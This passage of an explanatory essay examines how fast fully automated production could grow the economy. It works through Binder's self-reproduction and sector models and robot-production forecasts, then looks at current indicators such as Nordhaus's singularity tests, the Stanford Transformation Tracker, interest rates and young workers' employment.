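Binder, who posts as djbinder, answered that chips make up too small a share of the capital to hold back an economy designed for growth. If chip factories take longer to build, the economy can start with more of them. But he had not investigated the question in detail, and he acknowledged that one of his larger sectors could contain a hidden bottleneck.

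The reply is fairly convincing for steady growth. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, a three-year wait makes equipment effectively about six times as expensive (*e*^(0.6 × 3) = 6.0). Binder's test, which makes robots and computers ten times as expensive, roughly covers this, and output still doubles in about two years. The reply is much weaker for the period before growth becomes steady, when the economy has to build those extra chip factories with today's equipment and expertise. It also depends on money being able to buy more capacity. If only a few firms know how to make an essential tool, that tool can limit everything else even if it accounts for a small share of total spending, just as a small energy shortage would leave factories idle in the two-product example.

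### Fast growth at a constant rate

All these rates describe constant exponential growth, as in the AK model. As long as technology stays the same, each machine takes as long to copy itself in the tenth year as in the first, so the growth rate does not rise. Davidson and Hadshar likewise conclude that the growth rate of robots stays constant if robot technology and resources do not change.

Better methods would raise the rate, as the shift from 0.6 to between 1 and 2 a year shows. Growth would accelerate while the economy adopted them, but each set of methods has its own finite rate. Even an economy that doubled every 16 days would be growing exponentially.

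The start of such growth could still be a discontinuity relative to the past. If an economy switched overnight from growing 2 percent a year to a self-reproduction rate of 0.59, its output after one year would be almost thirty years ahead of the old trend, well above AI Impacts' threshold of ten. The rate doesn't imply an overnight switch, and *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (2026) rules one out because today's economy would first need several years to build up the industries that make machines.

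## From a reproduction rate to an amount of output

Automated production that grows at a rate of 0.6 a year becomes 403 times as large in ten years. How much that adds to a country's output depends on how much automated production there was at the start. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A robot working around the clock works as many hours as about 4.4 people, so it would take some 38 million robots to match the 165 million workers in the United States. If the 16,000 robots doubled every year, there would be 32 times as many after five years, but they would supply only 1.4 percent as much labour as those workers. It would take a little over 11 years for the robots to match the workers' labour.

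The multiple also depends on how much of the output goes back into production and on when growth stops. At 0.6 a year, output rises 20-fold in five years if the owners reinvest all of it, and in ten years if they reinvest half. If they reinvest all of it but a shortage of electricity stops growth after five years, output stays at 20 times its starting level.

### An automated sector inside an ordinary economy

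In the second part of his series on the industrial explosion, Binder works out a simple case. An ordinary economy produces *Y* a year and does not grow. Investors put a fraction *f* of that output into a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at its self-reproduction rate *g*.

1. The new sector's capital, *K*, grows from its own output and from the investors' money, so d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *fY*.
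2. If it starts from nothing, its capital after *t* years is *K* = (*fY*/*g*)(*e*^(*gt*) − 1).
3. If producing one unit of output a year takes *k* units of capital, the new sector matches the old economy when *K* = *kY*.
4. Putting that into step 2 and solving for *t* gives

*T* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*f*)

At that point total output has doubled. The table shows how many years this takes when *k* is 3, which is near the US ratio of capital to output.

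| Share of GDP invested in the new sector | *g* = 0.3 | *g* = 0.6 | *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 15 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 23 | 12 | 6.8 |

Binder treats 13 percent as a rough upper limit because that is what the United States now spends on buildings, equipment and housing. Cutting the share to 0.1 percent delays the doubling by only eight years when *g* is 0.6. The share is inside a logarithm, so each tenfold cut adds at most 3.8 years at that rate.

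The amount invested has a weak effect on the date of the doubling but a strong effect on output at a given date. After ten years at 0.6, total output is 30 times its old level if investors put in 13 percent of GDP and 1.2 times if they put in 0.1 percent. The eight-year delay is short compared with the uncertainty about when full automation will arrive, but it is long enough for an economy growing this fast to change enormously.

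The formula probably overestimates the wait by using a ratio of 3, which describes today's economy, including its houses and shops. A sector that grows by 0.6 a year from its own output has to produce at least 0.6 units a year from each unit of capital, so its ratio can't be above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. With that ratio, the first doubling takes 3.6 years instead of 4.5. On the other hand, the formula assumes that investors can immediately buy whatever machines the new sector needs, which could make it underestimate the wait.

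### The transition sector by sector

Factories can add machine tools only as fast as somebody makes them, and machinery is about 1 percent of US output. Binder therefore built a second model. It has 71 sectors, because the 398 he used for the self-reproduction rate made the calculation too slow. The model assumes that machines can do all the work from the first day. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each sector's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No sector can produce more than its equipment allows, and new equipment has to come from the output left after materials, replacement of worn equipment and consumption. Household consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels.

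The planner aims to make the economy as large as possible by the end of the period, with the mix of sectors that grows fastest. A planner who wanted only electricity, or only shoes, would do almost the same thing, building up the fast-growing mix first and switching to that product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because on a long journey it is faster to take the motorway even if neither end of the trip is on it.

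Utilities, mainly electricity, grow slowest among the sectors that matter for growth. They are already a large part of the economy, and power plants need a lot of capital. The table shows how many years their output takes to reach each level. These figures include the cost of robots and computers but not construction delays.

| Utilities output | Present hours | Emergency hours |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 | 2.4 |
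| Four times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

At present hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the third takes 1.5 years, because by then the economy has most of the machine builders and steelworks it lacked at the start. Free robots would bring the first doubling forward by only about two months.

Binder then added construction delays and a limit on investment. Each cell in the next table gives the years until utilities output doubles and then quadruples, at emergency hours.

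| Largest share of GDP invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, 3.8 | 4.1, 6.0 | 5.6, 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6, 4.5 | 4.3, 6.6 | 5.8, 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, 6.6 | 5.3, 8.5 | 6.7, over 10 |

With a half-year delay and half of GDP invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Investing more than about 70 percent of GDP makes no further difference, because the machine builders are already working at full capacity. In the AK model, by contrast, growth rises with every extra dollar of investment.

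Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for their parts hardly helps either. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most of those that a growing industrial economy wouldn't need are housing, shops and hospitals. People are using those, and a house is little use for building a factory. Even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of the parts, it would gain a few months at most.

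The sectors double at very different times, so their doubling times don't give a single date when "the economy" has doubled. Machinery and metals double within months and construction somewhat later. Consumption, by assumption, doesn't double at all in the basic version. Adding the sectors together requires weights, which raises the same problem as adding apples and brass. Binder uses utilities as his yardstick because everything needs energy.

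In a rough calculation, the size of the growth depends heavily on how output is measured. In the version of the model with fixed consumption, emergency hours and no delays, investment passes 60 percent of GDP by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. Consumption is about four fifths of GDP today. If the same amount of consumption is only 40 percent of GDP in year two, GDP at the model's fixed prices has doubled. If it is little more than 10 percent in year four, GDP has risen nearly eightfold, while utilities output has risen about fourfold. Households consume no more than before, because all the growth has gone into machines and factories.

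Prices would not stay fixed. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. GDP at current prices could therefore rise before output grew much. Binder also thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasted.

These dates assume a planner who makes no mistakes, so they are closer to the fastest transition possible with the assumed methods and delays than to a typical one. Real investors might take a year or two to believe in the opportunity, and the first automated building crews would have a lot to learn. Binder acknowledges this but points out that the economy would probably have shifted towards robots and machinery before full automation, which would shorten the wait. He doesn't estimate either effect. The model also assumes that the economy keeps using today's fuels, although an economy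 several times as large would soon run short of cheap oil.

### Tenfold output from people directed by AI

Output might start to rise before robots can do much of the work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. First AI directs human workers, then robot factories build more robot factories, and eventually very small machines assemble almost anything. In the first stage, a worker might wear a camera and microphone and get constant advice from an AI system that also plans the work of the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

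| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | A judgement that many office workers would change jobs |

The product is 12, which they round down to ten. The first two factors are based on measured differences, but the claim that AI could bring everyone up to the level of the best is a judgement. The factors may also overlap, because top firms do well partly by hiring top workers.

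Other evidence suggests a much smaller gain from better management. According to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a US factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets roughly 50 percent more from its inputs than the average factory. Management, research, computing and education explain only about a third of the spread between good and bad factories. Closing a third of the 50 percent gap would raise output by about 17 percent, compared with Davidson and Hadshar's factor of three.

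More workers, or better ones, also need equipment. On the bread island, doubling both the number of bakers and what each can do is equivalent to quadrupling the number of bakers. With the same ovens, that raises output only 2.3-fold (4^0.6). Combined with the 17 percent, output rises about 2.7-fold. That figure is no more reliable than ten, but it shows how far the estimate can fall even if we accept that the AI gives good advice.

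One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* thought its estimate was too high, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce could hardly double quickly, and because many office workers might prefer unemployment benefits to a factory job. Another passed on David Manheim's concern that the best workers might be many times better than the average, which would make the estimate too low. Benjamin Todd replied that studies have found such extreme differences mostly in elite knowledge work.

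The timing is harder to defend than the factors. In Binder's analysis, utilities take 4.9 years to grow eightfold, even when machines do everything around the clock and there are no construction delays. For physical output to grow tenfold within a few years, AI would therefore have to get far more out of each unit of electricity and each existing machine.

### From robot factories to nanotechnology

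For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar reach their doubling time of about a year in two ways. The one they trust more compares the value factories produce with the value of their physical capital. According to national statistics, US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the essay gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake). At that rate, factories take about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to cut this time by a factor of two to four, and they judge that other corrections, such as slow construction and night shifts, roughly cancel out. The reduction from two years to one is therefore a judgement.

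The other calculation starts from a manual worker's pay of $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and does twice as much per hour as an average worker, would do work worth six times that, or $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes rent for the factory, not the cost of building one, and rapid growth would require new factories. Including that cost raises the payback time to one to two years, and cheap AI planning would reduce it to about one year.

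Binder's estimate of roughly a year is similar, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and one of his collaborators with suggesting the comparison of factory output with factory capital.

They then ask how soon this growth would speed up. In many industries, costs halve after production doubles a number of times, often between one and ten. They found no trustworthy figures for robots, so they use these industries' figures and expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

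For the last stage, nanotechnology, Davidson and Hadshar have only analogies with living things. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, so they suggest days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for machines. A stock that doubled every six weeks would grow about 400-fold in a year. But flies and rats show only that something complicated can reproduce that fast, and Davidson and Hadshar don't estimate when anyone could build such machines. Without a starting date and a starting stock, this stage can't contribute to any estimate of output.

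### What robot makers could produce

Denain and Rivière begin with existing factories and their suppliers. Their figures for 2025 show how little humanoid production there is to build on.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
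| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The six-month doubling for humanoids is a poor basis for a forecast, since customers mostly buy them for research or publicity. The trend for four-legged robots is more informative because companies use them for inspection and security.

To estimate how much a sudden surge in demand could speed up the growth of robot production, Denain and Rivière looked at wars. American output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War drove up demand, and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, so the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 2.2. For Soviet tanks the factor was about 1.4. Applying the range of 1.4 to 2.2 to robots gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged machines and 10 to 16 months for the established types. However, this range leaves out two of their cases. Small drones had a factor of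 only 1.2 after the invasion of Ukraine, while American synthetic rubber output, which had hardly been growing, began to grow 4.65-fold a year.

The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Suppliers make about three million gearboxes of one essential type each year, and a simple humanoid needs six of them, so the world could make at most 500,000 humanoids a year, and fewer if other customers buy some of those gearboxes. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China with an unlimited budget, and two years or more in most Western countries.

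If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. These figures assume human engineers and factory workers, and mostly leave out robots that help build robots.

Binder's model reaches more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year at emergency hours, which fits the upper part of these forecasts reasonably well. It reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year, when robots would have to be building most of the robots. The model's 71 sectors don't list gearboxes separately, so it can't show whether one missing part would hold up the rest.

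Even ten million humanoids would add only modestly to output. If they all went to the United States, worked around the clock and did every job as well as a person, they would add about 27 percent to the country's working hours. In the bread island's production function, with no extra equipment, that raises output by 15 percent. By then, annual production of humanoids would have risen about 600-fold.

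### Output after five, ten and fifteen years

The next table gives output as a multiple of its level on the day machines become able to do all the work. In the last row, the baseline is instead output when AI begins to direct human workers. The figures are calculated from the assumptions in the first column and are not forecasts.

| Assumptions | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth of 2% a year | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
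| Simple model, *g* = 0.6, 0.1% of GDP invested | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| Simple model, *g* = 0.6, 13% of GDP invested | 2.4 | 30 | 590 |
| Utilities in the sector model, 50% of GDP invested, half-year delay | 2.5 | 11 | 50 |
| The same, with growth stopping at 20 times today's output | 2.5 | 11 | 20 |
| Utilities in the sector model, no investment limit, no delay | 8.6 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Whole economy grows at 0.59 from the first day | 19 | 370 | 7,000 |
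| Tenfold rise by year 5 under AI direction, then doubling every year | 10 | 320 | 10,000 |

The simple model assumes a capital ratio of 3 and an old economy that doesn't grow. After Binder's published doublings end, the sector rows continue at 2.3 years per doubling with the investment limit and at his maximum rate of 0.71 without it. The 20-fold limit is the low bottleneck ceiling for an economy in which people must still do one task in twenty. The rate of 0.59 comes from the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* and accounts for waiting times but not consumption. If the counterfactual is ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, the 11 in year ten becomes a size of about 9.

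The row in which the whole economy grows at 0.59 mistakenly applies the self-reproduction rate to today's output. The simple model with 13 percent invested grows at almost the same rate, but its output is only about a twelfth as large in both year ten and year fifteen. An economy that has to build its automated industries first never makes up the lost time, even after its growth reaches the full rate.

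The largest entries are probably unreachable. The Earth receives roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use roughly 20 terawatts. If the whole world followed one of the paths that end at 7,000 or 10,000, and energy use grew in step with output, people would need about as much energy by year fifteen as the Earth receives from the sun.

Fast growth also makes the starting date much more important. If full automation arrives two years later than expected, an economy growing at 0.59 a year will be less than a third of its forecast size at any given date. At 2 percent a year, the same delay makes it 4 percent smaller.

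## Reading size and suddenness in current data

Almost every path in that table starts when machines become able to do all the work, which hasn't happened yet. Until then, economists can look for early signs of it in current statistics. They chose most of their indicators to detect explosive growth, so the indicators are more useful for tracking how the economy is changing than for measuring how much larger AI has made it.

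### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021) sets out six tests based on a simple growth model. The model, which an earlier version of the paper explains in detail (Nordhaus 2015), has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers and software that keep improving). As in growth accounting, each input's growth is weighted by its share of income. If effective capital grows by 10 percent a year and labour doesn't grow, output grows by 4 percent a year when capital's share is 40 percent and by 8 percent when it is 80 percent.

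Capital's share of income rises if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. Output then grows faster, and so does capital, because new capital comes out of output. Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 percent a year. Growth passed 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share passed 80 percent, and growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years, although the pace of innovation stayed constant.

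| Sign of an approaching singularity | Did Nordhaus find it? | What the test concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear, since estimates are close to 1 | Mechanism |
| Rising productivity growth | No | Acceleration |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes, but about a century from the threshold | Mechanism |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No | Mechanism |
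| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, but over a century from the threshold | Mechanism |
| Large productivity gains missing from the accounts | No | Size and acceleration |

Nordhaus extrapolated from the rise in capital's share since 2000, which was about 0.47 percentage points a year. At that pace, the share would go from roughly 40 percent to 80 percent by about 2100. He called the exercise primitive, put the uncertainty at 20 years either way, and concluded that the singularity was not near.

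None of the tests compares output with what it would have been without AI. The last one comes closest to measuring size, because if the accounts miss productivity gains, output is larger than recorded. An economy that AI had made 10 percent larger over twenty years could fail all six tests, since half a point of extra growth a year is easy to overlook.

The tests also differ in how much they depend on price indexes. The shares of capital and of information capital are ratios of dollar amounts in the same year, so Nordhaus considers them largely immune to errors in measuring prices. Productivity growth, the one test that measures acceleration directly, is subject to those errors and all the other problems of real GDP, so the tests of the mechanism are the most reliable. Productivity growth could also rise for reasons other than computers.

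Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that four of the six predictions in the 2015 version had the wrong sign. This counts against Nordhaus's model as a description of the recent past, but growth could accelerate in other ways. One commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the tests, objected that they use a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very opinionated model of technological change, but still took them as some evidence against an early singularity.

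*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which capital and labour can be complements at any given level of automation, but machines take over more tasks as data and capital accumulate. Output in this model can still become infinite in finite time. If automation works this way, an elasticity below 1 in today's statistics would not rule out a singularity.

### Stanford's twelve indicators

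The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes a monthly scoreboard of this kind, the Transformation Tracker. It uses three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. The researchers left out the elasticity because timely estimates are hard to produce and interpret, and unrecorded productivity because nobody regularly publishes figures for it.

They left out the ratio of capital to output because they are unsure which way it would move. Nordhaus expected it to rise. But an economy that grows by accumulating machines needs each machine to produce a lot, and Binder's automated sector would need a ratio below about 1.7, half the present US figure. Both could be right, because Nordhaus adjusts capital for quality. If computers keep improving, the quality-adjusted stock can rise relative to output even while its dollar value falls.

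The table gives the reading of 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| TFP growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
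| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets | Strong |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Its previous count, in *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), was seven neutral indicators, three mild and two strong as of May. The count changed because real interest rates moved from neutral to mild.

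The researchers score each indicator in five steps:

1. They convert shares to ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which, like a growth rate, has no upper or lower limit.
2. They fit a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually from 1997, and allow deviations from the line to persist for a while, as they do in a recession.
3. They simulate artificial histories from this model and fit the model again to each one, which allows for uncertainty about the line itself.
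4. From each refitted model they simulate values after 2019. They centre these on the line's value in 2010 and hold it flat from then on.
5. They compare the latest one-year average with the simulated range. A value at or above the 80th percentile is mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th is strong. A value at or below the 20th counts as contradictory.

These cut-offs can miss a large change. Suppose growth normally averages 2 percent a year with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Growth of about 3.3 percent or more would then count as mild evidence, and about 4.5 percent or more as strong evidence. If AI raised growth to 3 percent and kept it there, the indicator would typically stay neutral, even though output after ten years would be 10 percent higher than without AI.

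### Old trends that count as new evidence

The flat line in step four has a large effect on the scores. Suppose a share has risen by half a point a year since 1997, with a standard deviation of two points around its trend. It was 30 percent in 2010 and is 38 percent in 2026, exactly where the old trend would put it.

| Centre of the simulated range in 2026 | 80th percentile | 95th percentile | Score for 38 percent |
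|---|---|---|---|
| 30, flat since 2010 | 31.7 | 33.3 | Strong |
| 38, old trend continued | 39.7 | 41.3 | Neutral |

With the flat line, this indicator would already have been strong evidence in 2020, at 35 percent, two years before ChatGPT.

The lab gives two reasons for choosing the flat line. First, an indicator that had been falling should have to recover before it counts as evidence. If the share had instead fallen by half a point a year until 2019 and then stayed at 25.5 percent, by 2026 it would be far enough above its old trend to count as strong evidence, merely because it had stopped falling. Compared with the flat line, it would count as contradictory. Second, the lab wants a persistent trend, or lasting gains since 2010, to count as evidence in themselves.

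Whether the second reason is a good one depends on what the indicator is for. The flat line suits someone who wants to know how close the economy is to running without labour, because they should look at the level of capital's share, however it got there. Someone who wants to know whether AI has changed anything needs to compare the share with its earlier trend, so the flat line doesn't suit that purpose.

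The lab itself describes both indicators in the strong category as continuing old trends. PPI, a think tank, finds that labour's share in the US private sector has trended down since at least 1990, long before AI could have been responsible. Some of the change may not be real. Nordhaus notes that the usual figures for capital income include depreciation, mineral royalties and some income from work, and that housing may explain part of the rise. *Roundup 86 unintended consequences* describes work by the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that also traces part of the decline in labour's share to measurement problems.

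If machines were replacing people, we would still expect capital's share of income to rise. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* explains that as capital has grown, its returns have usually fallen fast enough to keep its share from rising sharply. If capital doubled and the return on each unit fell by half, capital's income would not change. If the return fell by only 30 percent, capital's income would rise by 40 percent. Returns would fall less if machines could replace workers more easily, but weaker competition or higher rents might have the same effect.

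The equipment indicator, information-processing equipment's share of business equipment, fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since recovered to its level in the early 2000s. That level counts as mild evidence now, but explosive growth did not follow the first time.

If all twelve indicators only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, between two and three would reach the 80th percentile by chance. In July, six did. Without the two old trends, four out of ten did. If the indicators moved independently, four or more would reach that level by chance about one time in eight.

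### Capital's share along the supply chain

The network-adjusted capital share is the indicator closest to the self-reproduction calculation. It measures how much of a dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital, counting the capital income earned at every supplier.

Suppose an automatic bakery on the bread island sells a loaf for $2. It has no workers, pays 80 cents for flour and passes the remaining $1.20 to the oven's owner. Measured at the bakery alone, capital's share is 100 percent. But the mill and the farms pay 60 of those 80 cents to workers and 20 to the owners of land and machines. Capital therefore gets $1.40 of the $2, and the network-adjusted share is 70 percent. For any product,

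*n* = *k* + *a*₁*n*₁ + *a*₂*n*₂ + …

where *k* is the part of each dollar of sales that goes directly to capital, each *a* is the part spent on one supplier's product, and each *n* with a subscript is that supplier's own network-adjusted share.

A share of 100 percent means that no one along the chain earns wages. The lab treats this as a complete self-replication loop, in which machines make more machines without human work. It tracks the share in electronics manufacturing, because that sector makes the machines AI runs on, and the highest share in any sector, because such a loop could first appear anywhere.

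In July the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any sector was below its peak from earlier in the century. So although capital's share of national income has kept rising, electronics production is no closer to running without people. This is probably the most useful result on the scoreboard for judging whether Binder's kind of growth is near.

The measure has weaknesses too. Ordinary input-output tables treat flour as an input but the oven as an investment. If the calculation follows only inputs like flour, the oven owner's $1.20 counts as capital income even if people built the oven by hand. A bakery could then reach 100 percent without being able to reproduce itself, so the share matters most in the sectors that make machines. High profits also raise the share, so a chip company with few rivals can have a high one and still depend completely on its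 engineers. The share also doesn't measure how fast the loop runs, which depends on how long machines take to pay for themselves.

### Interest rates as a signal

Real interest rates could show a coming transformation before output does. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them more. More productive machines would also raise the return on investment directly. Turning round the formula that Binder used for saving gives

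real interest rate = *ρ* + *η* × growth of consumption

where *ρ* is impatience and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *ρ* is 1 percent and *η* is between 1 and 2, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 3 percent raises the interest rate by one to two points. Expected growth of 20 percent would mean a real interest rate of 21 to 41 percent. The blogger Noah Smith has discussed the obvious puzzle: if AI were about to cause growth of 20 percent a year, real rates should have soared.

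They have not, which is good evidence that most investors don't expect growth like that soon. It is weaker evidence about what will happen, because investors can be wrong. It is also weak evidence about a smaller effect, since rates move by a point or two for many other reasons, such as government borrowing, central bank policy and the demand for safe assets. The lab uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds, so growth that began after 2036 would hardly affect it.

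An investment boom can also raise interest rates, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centres compete with other borrowers whether or not the data centres ever pay off. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab scored rates as mild evidence in July, but as neutral in an earlier version of the page, then called the Takeoff Tracker. Both versions include the same comment that rates are elevated but not decisively outside their historical range, so the new score probably reflects a small change near the cut-off.

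### Spending on AI and gains from using it

Building a data centre raises GDP in the year it is built, even if nobody uses it. Suppose a company spends $100 million on one, including $60 million on imported chips. GDP rises by at most $40 million, because it excludes imports, and by less if the builders would otherwise have been working elsewhere. If customers later use the data centre to produce $15 million more a year with the same workers and equipment, that gain appears as higher productivity in their industries. The $40 million stops adding to GDP when construction ends, while the $15 million a year continues for as long as the service does.

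Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that US spending on AI computing rose by about $130 billion in 2025. That is 0.4 percent of a $31 trillion economy, a noticeable part of one year's growth. It measures what the AI industry produced, but customers may have gained far more or less from a query than it cost.

Most of the evidence on the lab's scoreboard concerns spending. Purchases of equipment and software directly raise three of the indicators, and running data centres raises a fourth, electricity generation. If data centres used 5 percent of a country's electricity and their demand grew by 15 percent a year, they would add 0.75 percentage points to annual growth in electricity demand. All four indicators gave mild or strong evidence in July. Output, labour productivity and TFP, the three indicators that would best reflect gains from using AI, were all neutral.

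This is compatible with the 2.7 percent growth in US productivity that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, calculated for 2025, because one year can be well above the recent average and still be ordinary for the period since 1997. Brynjolfsson believes that AI caused the increase, but Smith says we don't know whether it did.

If AI caused the whole rise from the previous decade's average of 1.4 percent, the size of the change in 2025 was about 1.013, already more than Acemoglu expected for a whole decade. With a baseline of 2 percent, the size is 1.007. If something else caused the rise, such as a recovery from earlier disruptions, AI's effect could be close to zero.

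Better records of use would help settle this. Coyle and Poquiz compare two UK surveys in which 20 percent (2023) and 19 percent (2024) of firms were using or testing AI. Such surveys usually record whether a firm uses AI but not how much, so a company with one chatbot subscription counts the same as one that has automated its accounts. With the purchase data that Coyle and Poquiz propose, economists could check whether productivity rose most where firms used AI most.

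### Changes among young workers

Coyle and Poquiz note that a count of urban textile workers would have revealed the arrival of the factory. Payroll records are a modern equivalent. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 25,000 US firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with a recorded occupation when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The table shows annual employment growth since then.

| | Occupations most exposed to AI | Occupations least exposed |
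|---|---|---|
| All ages | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Ages 22 to 25 | −3.8% | 2.0% |

These rates imply that by April 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen about 18 percent relative to the least exposed. That is a fast change for a labour market, but this age group made up only 7.4 percent of the sample. Even if the gap applied to all of them, it would change total employment by only about 0.4 percent a year, which is easy to miss in a national figure.

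Researchers disagree about whether AI is the cause. The lab found that employment among young workers fell or grew more slowly in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but found no such pattern where they mostly work alongside it. In the original study, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues still found the decline after accounting for interest rates and remote work. But Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute a similar decline in junior hiring to remote work. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

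Even a proven effect on jobs would not show how much AI had changed output. If a firm uses AI to do its junior staff's work and produces the same amount, its employment falls and its productivity rises, but the economy's total output grows only if the people it no longer hires find other work.
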